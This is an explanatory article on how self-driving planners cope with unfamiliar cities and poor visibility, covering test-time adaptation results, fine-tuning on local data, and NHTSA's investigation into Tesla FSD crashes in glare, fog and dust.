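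Suppose the planner predicted that the car would have moved 5 metres by now, but it has moved only 4.4. The squared error is 0.36. If the changed weights would have predicted 4.8 metres, the error falls to 0.16 and the method keeps the change. If they would have predicted 5.1 metres, the error rises to 0.49 and the method restores the old weights.

The two measures correct each other's weaknesses. A model can reduce its uncertainty by becoming confident in a wrong prediction, and an accurate prediction of the car's last movement doesn't guarantee that the next plan avoids other cars. In a test with UniAD and heavy image noise, using only the position check removed 20% of the added L2 error but slightly increased collisions. Using both measures removed 30% of the added L2 error and 35% of the added collisions.

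### What adaptation achieved

In Singapore, adaptation reduced the Boston-trained SparseDrive's error from 1.32 to 1.25 metres in Holland Village, from 1.06 to 0.90 in One-North and from 1.08 to 0.98 in Queenstown. These reductions removed 10%, 36% and 21% of the increase over its error in Boston, so most of the increase remained in all three districts.

It did better on some kinds of damaged images. On average across six planners, it removed 58% of the L2 error added by artificial fog, 26% for snow and 25% for changes in brightness. It also removed 23%, 20% and 32% of the added collisions, respectively.

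These averages can give too much weight to tiny differences. For example, the 36.4% average for image noise includes 94.8% for a planner called CoIRL-AD, whose error had risen by only about 2 centimetres. The average for the other five planners is 24.7%.

The method also depends on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. Fang and colleagues added motion blur and random errors in position and heading to UniAD's inputs. Adaptation still removed 57.5% of the added L2 error when typical errors were 1 metre and 2 degrees, but only 3.9% when they were 2 metres and 5 degrees.

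A more basic problem is that a human drove the car in nuScenes. The car's actual position in step 2 therefore shows what a good driver did a moment earlier, so the planner gets the correct answer slightly late. When the planner drives the car itself, the actual position depends on its own plan. If it plans to go too fast and the car follows that plan, step 2 shows no error.

The nuScenes results are therefore probably better than the method would achieve in a car that drives itself. Fang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests with image noise on ten Bench2Drive routes, but none of these tests involved a new city. The Driving Score rose for all five models. TransFuser++ went from 50.0 to 59.3, compared with 73.4 on clean images. This is encouraging, but ten routes are few, and where the team had tried several settings for a model, it reported the one with the highest score after adaptation.

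### A few minutes of local driving

Developers can instead record some driving in the new city and train the model further on it. In *RoCA*, SparseDrive's error in Singapore fell from 0.90 to 0.54 metres after the team did this. The Singapore training data amounts to only 1.7 hours in the split that Naeinian and colleagues used.

Much smaller amounts helped less. With a random 5% of the local data, or about five minutes, the error barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89 metres. With 15%, it fell to 0.82. In the other direction, 5% of the Boston data reduced the error more, from 1.01 to 0.77 metres.

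*RoCA* gets better results from the same amount of data. It adds a module that stores learned scene descriptions, each paired with a path that a human drove. The module predicts a path for a new scene from the most similar stored scenes, and its uncertainty rises when none of them is very similar. The team used this uncertainty to choose which local frames to train on, and the module's predictions to guide the planner's training. With 5% of the Singapore data, this reduced the error to 0.67 metres.

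With all the local data, *RoCA*'s advantage over ordinary training was smaller. The team's conference slides report an error of 0.49 metres for *RoCA* and 0.55 for ordinary training. At least by this offline measure, an engineer with an hour or two of local recordings would gain much more from training on them with either method than from choosing the better one.

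## Tesla's driving system in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates using only camera images. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Owners use FSD in whatever weather they drive in. A company can record more driving in a new city before sending cars there, but it can't choose when a car meets low sun or fog. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes that happened with FSD on when glare, fog or dust had degraded the view.

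### From four crashes to nine

The investigation began on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y and the other three involved Model 3s.

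NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the inquiry, dates the crash that killed the pedestrian to 28 November 2023, almost eleven months before the inquiry opened in October 2024. NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, in a second document with the same title. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) explains that this is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

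| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the fatal crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to its detector of poor visibility |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens the inquiry: 4 crashes, 2,410,002 vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | Engineering analysis: 9 crashes, 3,203,754 vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
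| 12 August 2026 | Deadline for 16 of the answers |
| 23 September 2026 | Extended deadline for the other 8 |

The nine crashes still include only one death. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. The 3.2 million figure is an estimate of how many vehicles have FSD, not how many have malfunctioned. It grew partly because the agency added the 2025 and 2026 model years.

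In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as FSD's failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. Since March 2026, it has described the problem as a failure to detect when the camera system is degraded and to warn the driver.

The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, including those for the details of each crash and for Tesla's own tests. NHTSA agreed, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Neither set of answers seems to be public, and Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case.

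### The detector and what it missed

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and at the same time added software called a degradation detection system. The system is supposed to detect when the cameras can't provide a usable view and alert the driver. Tesla hasn't published the design, but NHTSA's questions give a rough idea of it.

The agency asks about two versions, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it requests the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the number of correct and false alarms, and the cut-off at which the system triggers. This suggests that each version is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how degraded the view is, and that it triggers when the score passes the cut-off. Such a detector can also suffer from distribution shift. If Tesla's recordings contain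 few dust storms, the driving network and the detector may both fail in the same storm.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers in the first stage revealed further crashes in similar conditions where the detector missed the problem or warned too late. In each of these further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

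Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to an alert. The car travels 42 metres before the driver brakes and, at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, another 55 metres before it stops. At 100 km/h, it would cover those 97 metres in 3.5 seconds, so the alert has to come at least that long before impact. An alert two seconds before impact is too late to avoid the crash by braking, even if the driver is paying attention.

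Tesla could lower the cut-off so that the detector triggers sooner, but this would increase false alarms. Suppose visibility is bad in 1 minute of driving out of 1,000, and the detector triggers in 95% of the bad minutes and 1% of the good ones. Over 100,000 minutes, it would trigger in 95 bad minutes and 999 good ones, so 91% of its alarms would be false and drivers would probably learn to ignore them.

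NHTSA's questions suggest it suspects such a trade-off. It asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

Tesla started to develop an update to the detector the day after it reported the fatal crash. Its own analysis found that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA doesn't say which three. In March 2026 the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but it had concerns about both the original detector and the updated one.

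### Tesla's account

Tesla's general defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech* reports this defence while covering a separate NHTSA inquiry into traffic violations under FSD.

NHTSA's letter lists 15 public statements that could have given drivers a different impression. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asks Tesla whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies that the system can do more than it can.

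One of the 15 is Tesla's argument that its training data lets FSD react safely to any situation, however rare, because its cars together cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day, far more than in any dataset described so far. But the NoCrash experiments in CARLA showed that more driving doesn't necessarily mean more variety.

Tesla handles glare with a feature it calls direct photon counting. In an April 2025 earnings call, the company said this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve small differences in brightness that processing would remove. They can't help if the sensor has reached its maximum reading, and they would help less with fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

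Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to some customers on 21 November 2026. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), a new image encoder trained on millions of internet videos improved the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* points out that Tesla hasn't explained how it calculated that figure. Training the encoder on such broad data is sensible for weather that looks unfamiliar, since encoders with broad earlier training helped in the VISTA and NAVSIM experiments. It is less likely to help when glare, fog or dust keeps the necessary information out of the image.

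### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog droplets a hundredth of a millimetre wide with little loss. It also measures distance and relative speed directly. However, ordinary car radar measures direction only coarsely, so a driving system using it can mistake a bridge over the road for a vehicle on it. Lidar measures direction much more finely, but like a camera it relies on light, which fog and dust scatter.

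In private messages that Electrek later published, Musk defended removing radar from Tesla's cars. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. He argued that the radar then available added more noise than information, so a car would be safer without it. Electrek calls this an admission that radar with cameras is safer, but Musk conceded that only for high-resolution radar. Electrek's stronger point is that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes.

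Both sides can be right, depending on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose the camera's typical error in the distance to the car ahead is 2 metres, and the radar's is 4 metres because it sometimes picks up a different object. If the errors are independent, a plain average of the two has a typical error of 2.2 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. With 80% of the weight on the camera and 20% on the radar, the error falls to 1.8 metres.

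If fog raises the camera's error to 20 metres, the combined error with the same weights is 16 metres. If the car instead gives the radar 96% of the weight, the error falls to 3.9 metres. Radar therefore helps much only if the car recognises that its cameras have become unreliable, which NHTSA says Tesla's detector failed to do. Nor does an additional sensor guarantee that a car will avoid obstacles, since TransFuser++ hit some in CARLA that were obvious in its lidar data.

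The dispute has become part of the investigation because Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the emails, tests and data behind it. Tesla's answer to this request was one of the eight due in September. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss. The title fits that reading, but Electrek hasn't seen the document.

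### Crashes without a count of safe miles

To tell whether FSD is unusually dangerous in fog, one needs to know how many crashes it had and how many miles it drove in fog. Nine crashes would mean one per 1.1 million miles if it drove 10 million miles in fog, but one per 111 million if it drove a billion. Nobody outside Tesla knows the mileage, and Tesla may not know it either. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer may not be enough to calculate the crash rate in fog.

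Tesla's figures, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), give 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, and 2.1 million when people drive Teslas themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Teslas therefore go 2.4 to 2.7 times as far between major collisions with FSD on, but the figures combine all driving conditions, so they don't show how well FSD works in glare, fog or dust.

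A serious problem in rare weather can have little effect on an average like this. If 1% of FSD's miles were in poor visibility and crashes were 20 times as frequent there, its overall crash rate would be only 19% higher than in clear weather. Many drivers may also turn FSD off when it gets foggy, so some of the hardest miles would be counted as human driving.

The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD on, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, describes numerous crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection that has since been fixed.

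More recent crash totals are little help in judging the effect of poor visibility. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. There were 135 in March, but Playtech's *236 de accidente raportate într-o singură lună pentru sistemele Tesla de asistență* notes that a rise means little without the distance driven. Tesla also withholds the description of each crash and the software version from the public reports, so outsiders can't easily identify the crashes that happened in fog.

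The nine crashes are good evidence that the detector sometimes fails in ordinary kinds of bad visibility, but they don't show why FSD missed what was in front of it. The camera may not have recorded the obstacle, or it may have recorded it and the network failed to recognise it because the scene looked unfamiliar. The driver may also have been inattentive, but that wouldn't explain why FSD didn't brake.

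Crash videos could help to separate the first two. If a person can make out the vehicle ahead in the frames, the camera captured the necessary information. ACDC's annotators judged what was readable in the same way. NHTSA has requested the videos and the detector's training examples, but not the driving network's training examples, so it may still be unable to tell how much fog that network had trained on.

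Driver attention is also hard to reconstruct. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that, according to Tesla's manual, cabin-camera monitoring of the driver doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. People wear sunglasses when the sun is low, so the monitoring may stop just when glare affects the road-facing cameras. Tesla says the monitoring works better with sunglasses in version 15. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for FSD, which puts part of the blame on the missing alerts.

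### Operational design domains and driverless cars

Engineers can restrict a model to the conditions it handles well, called its operational design domain, instead of training it for every condition. The car then has to check whether it is still within that domain and do something safe when it isn't.

The limits on speed and visibility depend on each other. A car that can detect obstacles 50 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road can stop in time from 65 km/h. It would need 110 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Fog that makes motorway speed unsafe may therefore still allow slow driving in town.

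In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks which kinds of poor visibility weaken FSD, in which it stays on, in which it hands control to the driver, and which it can't recognise. The agency also asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The inquiry largely excludes ordinary rain and darkness because the agency assumes that wipers and headlights can deal with them.

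It is hardest to stop the car from driving in conditions it can't recognise. A rule against driving in thick fog has no effect if the software classifies the fog as clear air. Flooded roads pose a similar problem, because 10 centimetres of muddy water can look the same on camera as 60 centimetres. Tesla says version 15 is better at avoiding deep standing water, but gives no figures.

The car's response after it recognises the problem also matters, because stopping can be dangerous. In October 2025, two Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary on motorways in Florida and Arizona when other vehicles hit them from behind. Both crashes were fatal. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) reports that the published records don't show why the cars had stopped, so there is no reason to link the crashes to poor visibility. But a car that stops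 in its lane because of fog would create the same danger.

In poor visibility, FSD usually hands control to the driver. A driverless taxi has to slow down, find a safe place to stop or refuse the trip by itself. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with a small number of its Cybercabs in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that they lack conventional controls such as a steering wheel and brake pedal. A passenger therefore can't take over after a late alert. The agency opened an audit that day into how Tesla certified the cars as meeting federal safety standards, not how they handle fog or glare. The company running the service can, however, keep all its cars parked when the forecast is bad, which Tesla can't do with cars it has sold to private owners.
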